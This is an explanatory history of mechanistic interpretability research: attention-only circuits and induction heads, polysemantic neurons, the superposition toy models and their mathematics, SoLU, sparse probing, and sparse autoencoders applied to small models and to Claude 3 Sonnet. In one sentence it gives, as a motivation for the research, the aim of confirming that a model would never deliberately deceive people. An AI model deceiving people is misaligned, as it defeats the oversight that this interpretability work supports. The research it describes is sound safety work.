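The sum covers every attention head and every word that the head can attend to, including the current one. Each term links a word in the text to a prediction about the next word, so researchers don't have to work out what the quantities in between represent. Olah later described attention-only transformers as a special case in which this linearity avoids the problem of finding meaningful variables.

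Elhage and colleagues discovered what they called induction heads in two-layer networks. Suppose a text contains the name "Harry Potter" and later the word "Harry" again. A head in the first layer adds information to each word about the word before it, so "Potter" is marked as following "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, an induction head in the second layer attends to the word with that mark and raises the score of "Potter" as the next word. The researchers tested this account on sequences of random words repeated several times, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help. The heads still attended to the right positions.

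This success covered only part of a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had made much less progress on MLP layers, which contain two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They estimated that researchers could understand less than a third of the parameters without understanding the MLP layers, because many attention heads interact with those layers. They thought the clearest way forward required individually interpretable neurons, "which we've had limited success finding".

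They had expected the opposite because the activation function favours neuron axes and because an MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which should reduce the pressure for features to share neurons. In practice, they struggled even to form hypotheses about most neurons. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through the network, where neurons often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

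A neuron is not necessarily polysemantic just because researchers could not form a hypothesis about it, since it might track a single concept they did not recognize. By the end of 2021, the difficulty of understanding MLP layers was well established, but its cause was still a guess. In a comment added in February 2023, Olah called the lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness and recalled that the team had speculated that superposition was responsible.

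The attention-only networks avoided the problem of polysemantic neurons for a limited set of computations. The problem remained in MLP layers, where it looked more serious than in image networks, whose typical neuron Olah and colleagues had considered understandable. By June 2022, Olah was describing the search for interpretable neurons as arguably the central task of mechanistic interpretability.

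### Two research communities and an old problem

When the Circuits researchers turned to language, specialists in language processing had already been publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks since at least 2016. They examined individual neurons, trained simple classifiers on activations to see what information these contained, and intervened on networks to test their conclusions. In 2018 they founded BlackboxNLP, a popular workshop. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the two communities came to work on the same models.

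Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier's decision. The circuits approach was new among image researchers, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language processing it continued what the community was already doing. They do credit the work on induction heads with going beyond earlier descriptions of single attention heads by explaining how pairs of heads work together.

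Most of the newcomers came from outside language processing, and many were drawn by the argument that understanding AI systems could reduce the risk of catastrophe. Until mid-2023, they published mainly on blogs and forums such as LessWrong or shared results in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI capabilities. Many language-processing researchers did not know this community existed, and those who did complained on social media that it was reinventing their tools. Popular guides for newcomers often started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. One influential guide credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, a way of testing which internal activations affect an output, although two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

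The case for rediscovery is therefore good for methods but weaker for polysemantic neurons. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite only works from 2020 and 2021, including *Zoom In*, for the observation that one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Other, older work does contain precedents. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues described units that take part in many concepts, and in 2016 and 2017 image researchers published pictures of apparently mixed neurons. The Circuits researchers also did not present everything as new. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that others had made similar claims about features and universality, and Elhage and colleagues reviewed earlier research on attention heads and on BERT.

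Researchers had long observed polysemantic neurons, but describing them as an obstacle was largely new because few had previously tried to read a network's algorithm from its weights.

The separation between the communities may have had more effect on the search for a solution. In 2020, Olah and colleagues identified research on disentangled representations, which tries to make networks represent different properties separately, as the closest existing work on the problem. Arora and colleagues had already used sparse coding in 2016 to separate the senses of ambiguous words within their embeddings. Saphra and Wiegreffe list further work on sparse representations of language from 2018 onwards, several years before sparse autoencoders became the mechanistic community's preferred method for dealing with polysemantic neurons.

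## Superposition is named as the main threat to the program (2022–2023)

By mid-2022, researchers at Anthropic had superposition as an explanation for why they could not interpret most MLP neurons, but little evidence for it. In June, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Softmax Linear Units* that researchers often treated superposition as the default explanation of polysemantic neurons simply because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives. In September, much the same team published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which developed a mathematical theory of the idea and showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions.

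The team wanted to establish that a model would never behave in certain ways, such as deliberately deceiving people. The most promising approach they could see was to list every feature in the model. If each feature had its own neuron, listing the neurons would be enough. Under superposition, features don't each have their own neuron, so the team called it "a clear challenge" to this approach. They saw the same obstacle to understanding circuits through their weights: "We need to solve superposition for this to work in general."

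In October 2023, Olah recalled that a year earlier, superposition had been his biggest reason to worry that mechanistic interpretability would hit a dead end. He may have exaggerated the worry in contrasting it with his newer optimism, but it fits what his team wrote in 2022. The worry was about the field's most ambitious goal, a complete account of a network.

### A toy network with known features

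Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so nobody can simply count them and compare the total with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues got around this by inventing the features themselves. Each input x to their toy network is a list of n numbers, and each number is, by definition, the strength of one feature. With probability S, the sparsity, a feature is absent and its number is zero. Otherwise its strength is a random value between 0 and 1. The network must squeeze the list into m hidden values, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild the original list:

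h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with one column for each feature. The column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden space. The network reads each feature back along the same direction, which is what multiplying by Wᵀ does. It then adds an adjustable constant, the bias b, and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the total error, or loss:

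L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. It reflects that some features help a real network much more than others. For example, a classifier that must distinguish many dog breeds gains a lot from detecting floppy ears.

In one experiment, a network with two hidden dimensions received five features of differing importance. When all the features were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rarely they appeared.

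The mathematics shows why the ReLU makes such a difference. For a network without it, the loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first term is the cost of leaving features out, and it falls to zero when every feature has an arrow of length 1. The second is the cost of interference, and it falls to zero when all the arrows are perpendicular. Once the dimensions are full, adding another feature always costs at least as much in interference as it gains. With a ReLU, and with just one feature present at full strength, the second term becomes

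Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The ReLU removes negative interference, so it no longer causes error. A slightly negative bias can also remove small amounts of positive interference. The remaining error comes mainly from inputs in which several features are present at once, and these become rare as features become sparser.

### The smallest case: two features in one dimension

Two features and a single hidden value are enough to show the trade-off. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each feature is independently equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The features are equally important, and there is no bias. The network can store both by using the weights W = (1, −1), so that the hidden value is the first feature minus the second. There are four possible inputs:

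| Features present | Probability | Hidden value | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The network fails only when both features are present, so its expected squared error is 2p². With the weights (1, 0), it would instead store the first feature perfectly and drop the second, making an error of 1 whenever the second is present, for an expected error of p. If each feature is present 5% of the time, the expected error is 0.005 for storing both and 0.05 for dropping one. Without the ReLU, storing both would give an expected error of 2p, or 0.1, because each feature on its own would also produce a false reading of −1 for the other.

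If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, with I no greater than 1, storing both gives a loss of (1 + I)p² and dropping the second gives a loss of Ip. Storing both is better when p is below I / (1 + I). This threshold is one half for equally important features and about 0.09 when the second feature is a tenth as important as the first. As p falls past the threshold, the better of the two choices switches from (1, 0) to (1, −1), with no mixture in between.

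Elhage and colleagues called this kind of jump a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice. Using features with values between 0 and 1, they trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, then compared the results with the calculated losses of the simple arrangements. Both the training and the calculations produced a map with three regions, in which the network ignores the second feature, gives it the only dimension, or makes the two features share that dimension.

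Outside researchers checked these results before publication. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case without a bias exactly. He found that some of the transitions are gradual, and that when both features are common and important, the best network may represent them in almost the same direction and confuse them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reproduced the maps but found that they look quite different with other activation functions. Two researchers at OpenAI and several independent ones also reproduced some of the main results. The basic effect is therefore well supported, but the exact boundaries depend on details of the toy network.

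### Room for many nearly perpendicular directions

Superposition is useful in a large layer because high-dimensional spaces have room for a surprising number of directions that barely overlap, so the layer can hold many extra features.

A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions that are all exactly perpendicular, but more can fit if a small overlap is acceptable. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for a right angle and 1 for identical directions. It is a sum of 1,000 small products, one for each dimension. If the directions are random, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, so the overlap is typically only about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.03 here.

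Large overlaps are extremely rare. The share of all directions that overlap with a given one by more than ε, positively or negatively, is at most 2e^(−dε²/2), where d is the number of dimensions. When d is 1,000 and ε is 0.2, this is about four in a billion. Someone could therefore choose directions one at a time, avoiding any that overlap too much with an earlier choice, and each choice would rule out at most about four billionths of the space. They could choose more than 240 million directions this way, with every pair within 12 degrees of perpendicular. For a fixed ε, the number of directions they could choose grows exponentially with d.

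A network may not be able to use all these directions, because small overlaps add up when many features are present together. Elhage and colleagues estimated the limit using compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists of numbers from fewer measurements. If each feature is present in a fixed share of inputs, the number of features that a toy network can recover grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The limit rises as features become rarer. By their formula, it increases about 22-fold if the share falls from 5% to 0.1%.

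### Polysemantic neurons in a network that computes

This first toy network applies no activation function to its hidden values, so they are not strictly neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network, this time with real neurons, to output the absolute value of each input feature, which could now be negative. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since the absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

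They gave this network 100 features and only 40 neurons. When features were usually present, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became sparser, a few neurons began to represent several of the less important ones. When each feature was present in only 0.1% of inputs, every neuron was highly polysemantic, but the network still computed useful approximations. Superposition can therefore affect a network's calculations as well as how it stores information.

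At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and one or more others with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, so a researcher who looked only at those would think the neuron had one meaning. Researchers had found something similar with neurons in language models.

### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues defined a solution to superposition as any method that lets researchers list all the features of a network. They described three general approaches:

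- Train networks that do not use superposition.
- Leave the network alone, and find a set of directions, larger than the number of dimensions, that describes how it stores features.
- Combine the two, by changing the network so that the directions are easier to find afterwards.

They expected all three to work on toy networks and to be very difficult for large language models.

The first approach is easy in a toy network. Penalizing the total size of the hidden activations removes superposition, but the network then performs worse. In a language model the drop in performance could be large, because many features are extremely sparse. For example, Elhage and colleagues noted that language models knew of several members of their team, whose names presumably appeared less than once in a million words or word fragments. A model without superposition would need far more neurons to keep all such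 features.

*Toy Models of Superposition* suggested that mixture-of-experts models might avoid superposition, because models are limited mainly by the amount of computation rather than the number of neurons. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks on each input, so it can have neurons for rare subjects, such as Harry Potter, without running them on scientific papers. Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger also found a way to train toy networks whose neurons each had one meaning. They reported in the same paper that, at least in some cases, this might have no drawback.

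The second approach does not affect the model's performance, but researchers must work out how many features to look for. They must also analyse the activations of perhaps millions of neurons on billions of pieces of text, and possibly find a thousand times as many features as neurons. The team shared early work on this approach in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), and it led to the sparse autoencoders that soon dominated the field.

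### SoLU and the features it seemed to hide

The team had already tried the first approach before the toy models appeared. *Softmax Linear Units* describes a new activation function, SoLU, designed to encourage one feature per neuron. Ordinary activation functions treat each neuron separately, but SoLU makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, giving most of the total to the largest numbers. If four neurons receive the values 4, 0, 0 and 0, SoLU leaves them almost unchanged. If they receive 1, 1, 1 and 1, it reduces each to 0.25. SoLU therefore preserves features that rely on a single neuron and weakens those spread over many.

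To test the effect, Elhage and colleagues trained language models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Team members examined 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model of the same size, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

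| Size of model | Interpretable neurons, ordinary model | Interpretable neurons, SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The improvement helped the team understand layers they had previously been unable to interpret. In early layers, for example, they found three neurons that responded to the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. They did not know why the improvement shrank in the largest model, but its neurons might have represented more sophisticated concepts that take longer to recognize.

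However, SoLU on its own made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed overall size, immediately after SoLU. They had hoped this would only improve training, but later suspected that it also undid some of SoLU's effect. When a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU makes all their activations small, and LayerNorm can enlarge them again before they reach the next layer. Features in superposition could therefore pass through the layer in activations too small for researchers to notice.

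One member of the team checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. Hidden features would produce this pattern, but he examined only one neuron this way and knew which stage each example came from.

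Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU made some features clearer but others even harder to find. They also thought they had the first real evidence for superposition over other explanations, because performance fell when they suppressed superposition and recovered when adding LayerNorm let the model use it again. They rightly called this evidence circumstantial, since LayerNorm could have improved performance for other reasons. A version of the 16-layer model with LayerNorm but not SoLU also showed about half the gain in interpretable neurons.

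The team later lost confidence in the measurement, as they explained in a note added to the paper. The strongest activations show only what a neuron does when it is very active, and SoLU favours large activations. The share of apparently interpretable neurons can therefore rise without many more neurons having a single meaning. SoLU showed that a model's design affects how easy its neurons are to interpret, but it did not solve superposition.

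### Looking for superposition in language models

The toy networks showed what superposition would look like, and Gurnee and colleagues searched for it in seven Pythia models, which are openly available language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to detect a feature using at most a chosen number of neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron may be dedicated to the feature. If it takes several, the model may have spread the feature over them.

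Their clearest evidence for superposition came from 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. They found many neurons in early layers that detected one of these terms almost perfectly and ignored its two words in other combinations. But when they ran the models on much more text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Looking only at the 20 examples that activated a neuron most strongly would have missed most of this variety.

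Three neurons in one layer of a Pythia model responded to "social security". None was reliable individually, but the sum of their activations separated the term almost perfectly from every other word combination tested. This works because a phrase that activates one of the neurons by accident rarely activates the other two. Short phrases also suit superposition particularly well, because only one phrase of a given length can end at a given point in a text.

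Gurnee and colleagues supported this with evidence from the weights. A simple mathematical model of how neurons could detect phrases in superposition implied that these neurons should have large input weights and large negative biases. They found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the layers, where they had also found the polysemantic phrase detectors.

In the middle layers, by contrast, some neurons seemed to respond to only one kind of text, such as French or the programming language Go. Fixing the French neuron at zero raised the smallest model's average prediction error (its loss) on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, removing one such neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%. Some important features therefore seem to have their own neurons, as in the toy networks, although Gurnee and colleagues stressed how hard it is to rule out that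 such a neuron also responds to a second, very rare feature.

Gurnee and colleagues believed they had found the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. Their evidence is good but incomplete. A classifier that needs several neurons may be detecting a combination of simpler features, such as "living", "female" and "football player", each with its own neuron. This objection is weaker for the compound terms because the neurons involved had so many unrelated meanings. But 21 terms are far fewer than the neurons in a layer, so the study did not meet their own standard for conclusive proof, which requires finding more features than neurons.

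In the same month, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI published a much broader but shallower survey, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. GPT-4 first read passages of text marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then predicted the neuron's activations from this description alone. A description scored higher when the predictions were closer to the real activations.

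OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that most descriptions scored badly. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had a description that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activations. Even the good scores were not very reliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the neurons with the highest-confidence descriptions. It checked whether each neuron responded to all mentions of the supposed concept and to nothing else, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled that concept. The descriptions had high error rates, and the interventions gave little sign that the neurons played the causal role described.

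These results confirmed that short descriptions of single neurons explain little of what happens in GPT-2, but they did not show why. Either superposition or a neuron with one complicated or unfamiliar meaning would produce low scores. The method was also limited, since GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and scores improved when it revised its explanations after considering possible counterexamples.

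### What the toy model proved and what it assumed

*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that ordinary training can produce superposition and polysemantic neurons, and it identified conditions in which they improve performance. The researchers created the features and could see how the toy networks stored each one, so they observed superposition directly rather than inferring it. This ruled out the objection that superposition was impossible or too inefficient for a network to learn.

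"Toy Models of Superposition" did not prove that language models meet the conditions under which its small networks used superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They assumed that the world has a very large number of separate features, most of them absent at any moment, and they trained the network to reconstruct every feature. A language model only has to predict text, so it can discard any feature that does not help. If there are fewer features worth keeping than neurons, superposition is unnecessary, and the model's polysemantic neurons must have another cause. Some researchers argued in 2026 that this was often the case.

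Most of the early experiments also treated features as independent. In further experiments, the toy networks tended to use perpendicular directions for features that often occur together, and to let features that never occur together interfere with one another. Real features are probably related in more complicated ways, and Elhage and colleagues said they were far from a full theory of how these relationships affect the arrangement of features. They also suspected that the neat pentagons and other shapes were at least partly a quirk of the toy network.

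"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) argues that its theory applies to real networks because it matches several observations of them. Many real layers mix neurons that have one meaning with neurons that have several (polysemantic neurons), as some of the toy networks do. In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the simple edges detected earlier. In language models, neurons in the first MLP layer are extremely polysemantic, perhaps because that layer has to distinguish many rare meanings of the same word.

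This support is weaker than it looks. Researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, so the existence of these neurons is not a new test of it. The other two observations are that polysemantic neurons are more common in the late layers of one type of network and in the early layers of another. The theory can explain both only by supposing that features are sparsest in those layers. Nobody had measured how sparse the features were, and Elhage and colleagues listed this among their open questions. The pattern of weights that Gurnee and colleagues found in early layers is better evidence, because they derived it from a model of superposition before looking for it.

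The theory also assumes that features are directions in a model's activations. A comment by Neel Nanda in *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a case in which this assumption could have failed. Other researchers, including Martin Wattenberg, had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A complex classifier could tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, but a simple one that could only read directions did badly. Olah suggested that the model might still be using directions, but for different features. Nanda independently had the same idea and found that the model represented whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The simple method could easily read directions for these features, and when Nanda changed the activations along them to represent a different board, the model made moves that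 were legal on that board. The result supported the assumption, but only in a model trained on a single board game.

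## Sparse autoencoders and the announcement that the problem was now engineering (2022–2024)

Elhage and colleagues had listed three ways to overcome superposition. The one that progressed fastest was to leave the network unchanged and search its activations for more directions than it has neurons. This search, called dictionary learning, dates from the 1990s, and Arora and colleagues had applied it to word embeddings in 2016. Between 2022 and 2024, interpretability researchers adopted a simple version, the sparse autoencoder, and applied it first to synthetic data and eventually to Claude and GPT-4. In October 2023, when the largest published success was still on a very small model, Anthropic announced that the main remaining obstacle was engineering.

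### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce the activations of another network. To get training data, researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and record one layer's activations, a list of numbers, at every token (a word or part of a word). The autoencoder's hidden layer usually has many more units than the list has numbers, but a penalty keeps most units at zero for any one token.

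The version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used in *Towards Monosemanticity* has two steps. An encoder turns the activations x into a list of strengths f, one for each entry in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

A decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions dᵢ, each of length 1:

x′ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts the encoder weights Wₑ, the directions dᵢ and the constants bₑ and b_d to reduce

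L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active entries. Researchers choose λ, where a larger value gives fewer active entries but a less accurate reconstruction. They usually call the dictionary entries "features", although whether the entries match the features the network itself uses is an open question.

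In the earlier example, a layer of two neurons stores cars, cats and dogs as three directions 120° apart. A sparse autoencoder for this layer could have a dictionary of exactly these directions, an encoder that measures the activations along each of them, and constants of zero. A car at strength 2 gives both neurons an activation of 1.41.

| Dictionary entry | Direction | Reading | Strength after the ReLU | Contribution to the copy |
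|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.71, 0.71 | 2 | 2 | 1.41, 1.41 |
| Cat | −0.97, 0.26 | −1 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Dog | 0.26, −0.97 | −1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The copy is perfect, and the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary of the two neuron axes could also copy these activations perfectly, but it would need two entries at strength 1.41 each, raising the penalty to 2.83λ. Training therefore favours the "car" direction, even though nobody has labelled any input as a car.

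In the same example, if a car and a cat both appear at strength 1, the encoder outputs 0.5 for each, so the copy is only half as large as it should be. More powerful dictionary learning methods can separate such mixtures better. Bricken and colleagues tried several but worried that these methods might recover features that the language model could not access. An autoencoder's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at detecting features in superposition.

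The other weakness, which researchers call shrinkage, comes from the penalty. A reader's comment on Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) gives the simplest case, in which one entry with strength f must reproduce the number 2 and λ is 1. The loss is (2 − f)² + f, which is lowest when f is 1.5 rather than 2. In general, the best strength is too low by λ/2. Several later designs try to remove shrinkage.

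### From invented data to small language models

The Conjecture report, by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, appeared three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*. Conjecture is an AI safety company, and its policy at the time was to publish rough results quickly. Like Elhage and colleagues, the three researchers invented the features so they could check the answer. They chose random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and added a few of them together to make each artificial activation. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to appear together.

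The autoencoder's learned directions closely matched the true ones. The researchers had thought it might reproduce the activations well while using the wrong directions. The match held for values of λ across almost a tenfold range, and for dictionaries up to about eight times as large as the true number of features.

Conjecture then applied the method to a small six-layer language model whose true features were unknown. One of its substitute tests compared dictionaries of different sizes, which should agree if they have all found the true features. Dictionaries trained on the invented data agreed with each other, but those trained on the language model often did not. Conjecture concluded that it could not tell whether the method had found the model's features.

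The report also warned that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training them. This warning rested on weak evidence that a model with 256 dimensions used more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving a number, because many people had read too much into it, and suspected the team had not trained the autoencoders for long enough.

Sharkey later supervised a project that gave clearer results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied the residual streams of two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single GPU.

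They scored the dictionary entries with the method Bills and colleagues had developed for neurons, but used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 to predict the activations from each description. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. The first five entries in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the entry that scored 0.55 as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it.

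On average, dictionary entries in the early layers scored far higher than the axes of the residual stream, random directions, or directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that features in later layers might be more complex, or easiest to understand through their effect on the output, which GPT-4 could not see.

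They also tested whether the entries affected the model's behaviour. The model should complete a sentence like "Alice and Bob went to the store, and Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". The researchers replaced some of the model's dictionary activations with those from a similar sentence about a different person, and measured how closely its predictions then matched its predictions for that sentence. For an equally close match, they needed to replace fewer dictionary entries than directions from principal component analysis, a standard method. In another test, removing an entry that responded to apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to continue with "s".

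Cunningham and colleagues concluded that a scalable method could resolve superposition in language models. Their evidence was weaker than this claim in two respects. First, the residual stream's axes are not special, so a dictionary could score higher than they do just by finding a better rotation. Dictionaries with fewer entries than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. The higher scores therefore show that the directions were more interpretable, but not that the model represented more features than the residual stream has dimensions. Second, the method worked less well on MLP layers, where the difficulty of interpreting neurons had arisen. Many dictionary entries there never activated, sometimes leaving fewer working entries than neurons.

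### One layer with 512 neurons

At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train language models without superposition, as the SoLU project had. Even when they let only one neuron activate at a time, which makes superposition impossible, the neurons were still polysemantic.

To see why, suppose a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron switches on only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and switches on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, but its predictions are better on average, with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

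Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a language model's design would not be enough to give every neuron one meaning. Neurons with several meanings persisted even in networks without superposition, the property blamed for them. This shows that removing superposition from ordinary language models would not by itself make their neurons readable, though it does not show that those models lack superposition.

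In "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023), Anthropic researchers applied sparse autoencoders to what they called the simplest language model they profoundly did not understand. It had one layer of attention heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. They recorded the MLP activations at 8 billion tokens and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries. Most of the analysis concerned a dictionary with 4,096 entries, of which 168 never activated on a sample of 100 million tokens.

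One entry responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training text was in Arabic script, but it made up 81% of the tokens that activated this entry, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. When the researchers fixed the entry at a high value, the model wrote Arabic characters after a list of ordinary numbers. No single neuron matched this entry. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. A second network, trained from a different random starting point, had a closely matching entry.

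Bricken and colleagues admitted that they had picked such examples because they were easy to analyse. To assess typical entries, team member Adam Jermyn scored a random sample of dictionary entries and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the full range of activations because the team had learned from SoLU that looking only at the strongest can hide a neuron's other meanings. He gave points for confident, specific explanations that fitted both the examples and the words that the neuron or entry made more likely.

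| Measure | Neurons | Dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|
| Median human score (above 8 was "quite interpretable") | 0 | 12 |
| Claude's accuracy in judging, from a description, which words become more likely (guessing gives 50%) | 58% | 74% |

A score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about what the neuron did. Jermyn, a member of the team, was the only human scorer and rated 412 ranges of activation from 162 dictionary entries and neurons, but the automated test supports the same conclusion. The explanations fitted weak activations less well than strong ones, which Bricken and colleagues recognised as a possible sign that the learned directions were slightly wrong.

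To check whether the entries merely reflected patterns in the text, they also shuffled the network's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a new dictionary on its activations. Many of the new entries each responded to a single token, and the researchers could not make sense of most of the others. The richer entries in the original dictionary therefore depended on what the network had learned.

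The number of features in the network was less clear. Larger dictionaries often split one entry into several more specific ones, and one dictionary contained over a hundred entries that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing. Bricken and colleagues treated dictionary size as a way to choose how much detail to see. This is convenient for exploring a network but a problem for listing all of its features, because the length of the list depends on the dictionary size the researcher picks.

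### "Engineering rather than science"

When Anthropic announced the work in October 2023, it wrote that, for the first time, it saw the next main obstacle to understanding large language models as "engineering rather than science". The same month, Olah similarly described superposition as now primarily an engineering problem, which was still hard but carried less fundamental risk.

The experiments showed only that a sparse autoencoder could divide one MLP layer of a very small language model into parts that were much easier to interpret than the layer's neurons, and that some of these parts had the expected effects on the model's output. This was real progress on MLP layers, which Elhage and colleagues had been largely unable to interpret in 2021. Work by Cunningham and colleagues gave some reason to expect similar results in models with several layers.

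However, a one-layer network is an unusually easy case. Its MLP layer comes immediately before the output, so each dictionary entry raises or lowers the scores of particular words almost independently of the others. In a deeper network, later layers transform these effects in complicated ways. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this difference made their results less likely to carry over to larger models.

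They also left open scientific questions that a larger computer would not settle. They had found no satisfactory single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, so they relied on several imperfect signals, including their own impressions. They could not say how much of the layer they had explained. They also described splitting a model into parts as only the beginning of mechanistic interpretability, since researchers would still have to work out how the parts interact. The announcement is easier to defend as a statement about the next step, which was to train much bigger dictionaries, than about interpreting large language models in general.

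### Millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet

Less than eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling. In its summary of the project, Anthropic wrote that the work involved both an "engineering challenge" and "scientific risk", because large models behave differently from small ones and the technique might not have worked.

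The team trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 entries were active at a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

Some of the entries were far more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. When the researchers set this entry's activation to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

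Another entry responded to errors in computer code. It activated on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it activated on attempts to divide by zero. Raising its activation made Claude report an error in code that had none, and lowering it made Claude predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. The researchers had labeled the entry by what activates it, not by its effects, so these interventions are strong evidence that Claude uses the entry roughly as its label suggests.

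The entries also did not simply duplicate individual neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of entries had activations with no correlation above 0.3 to those of any neuron in an earlier layer. In an automated comparison of 100 random entries with 100 random neurons, the entries were significantly easier to explain.

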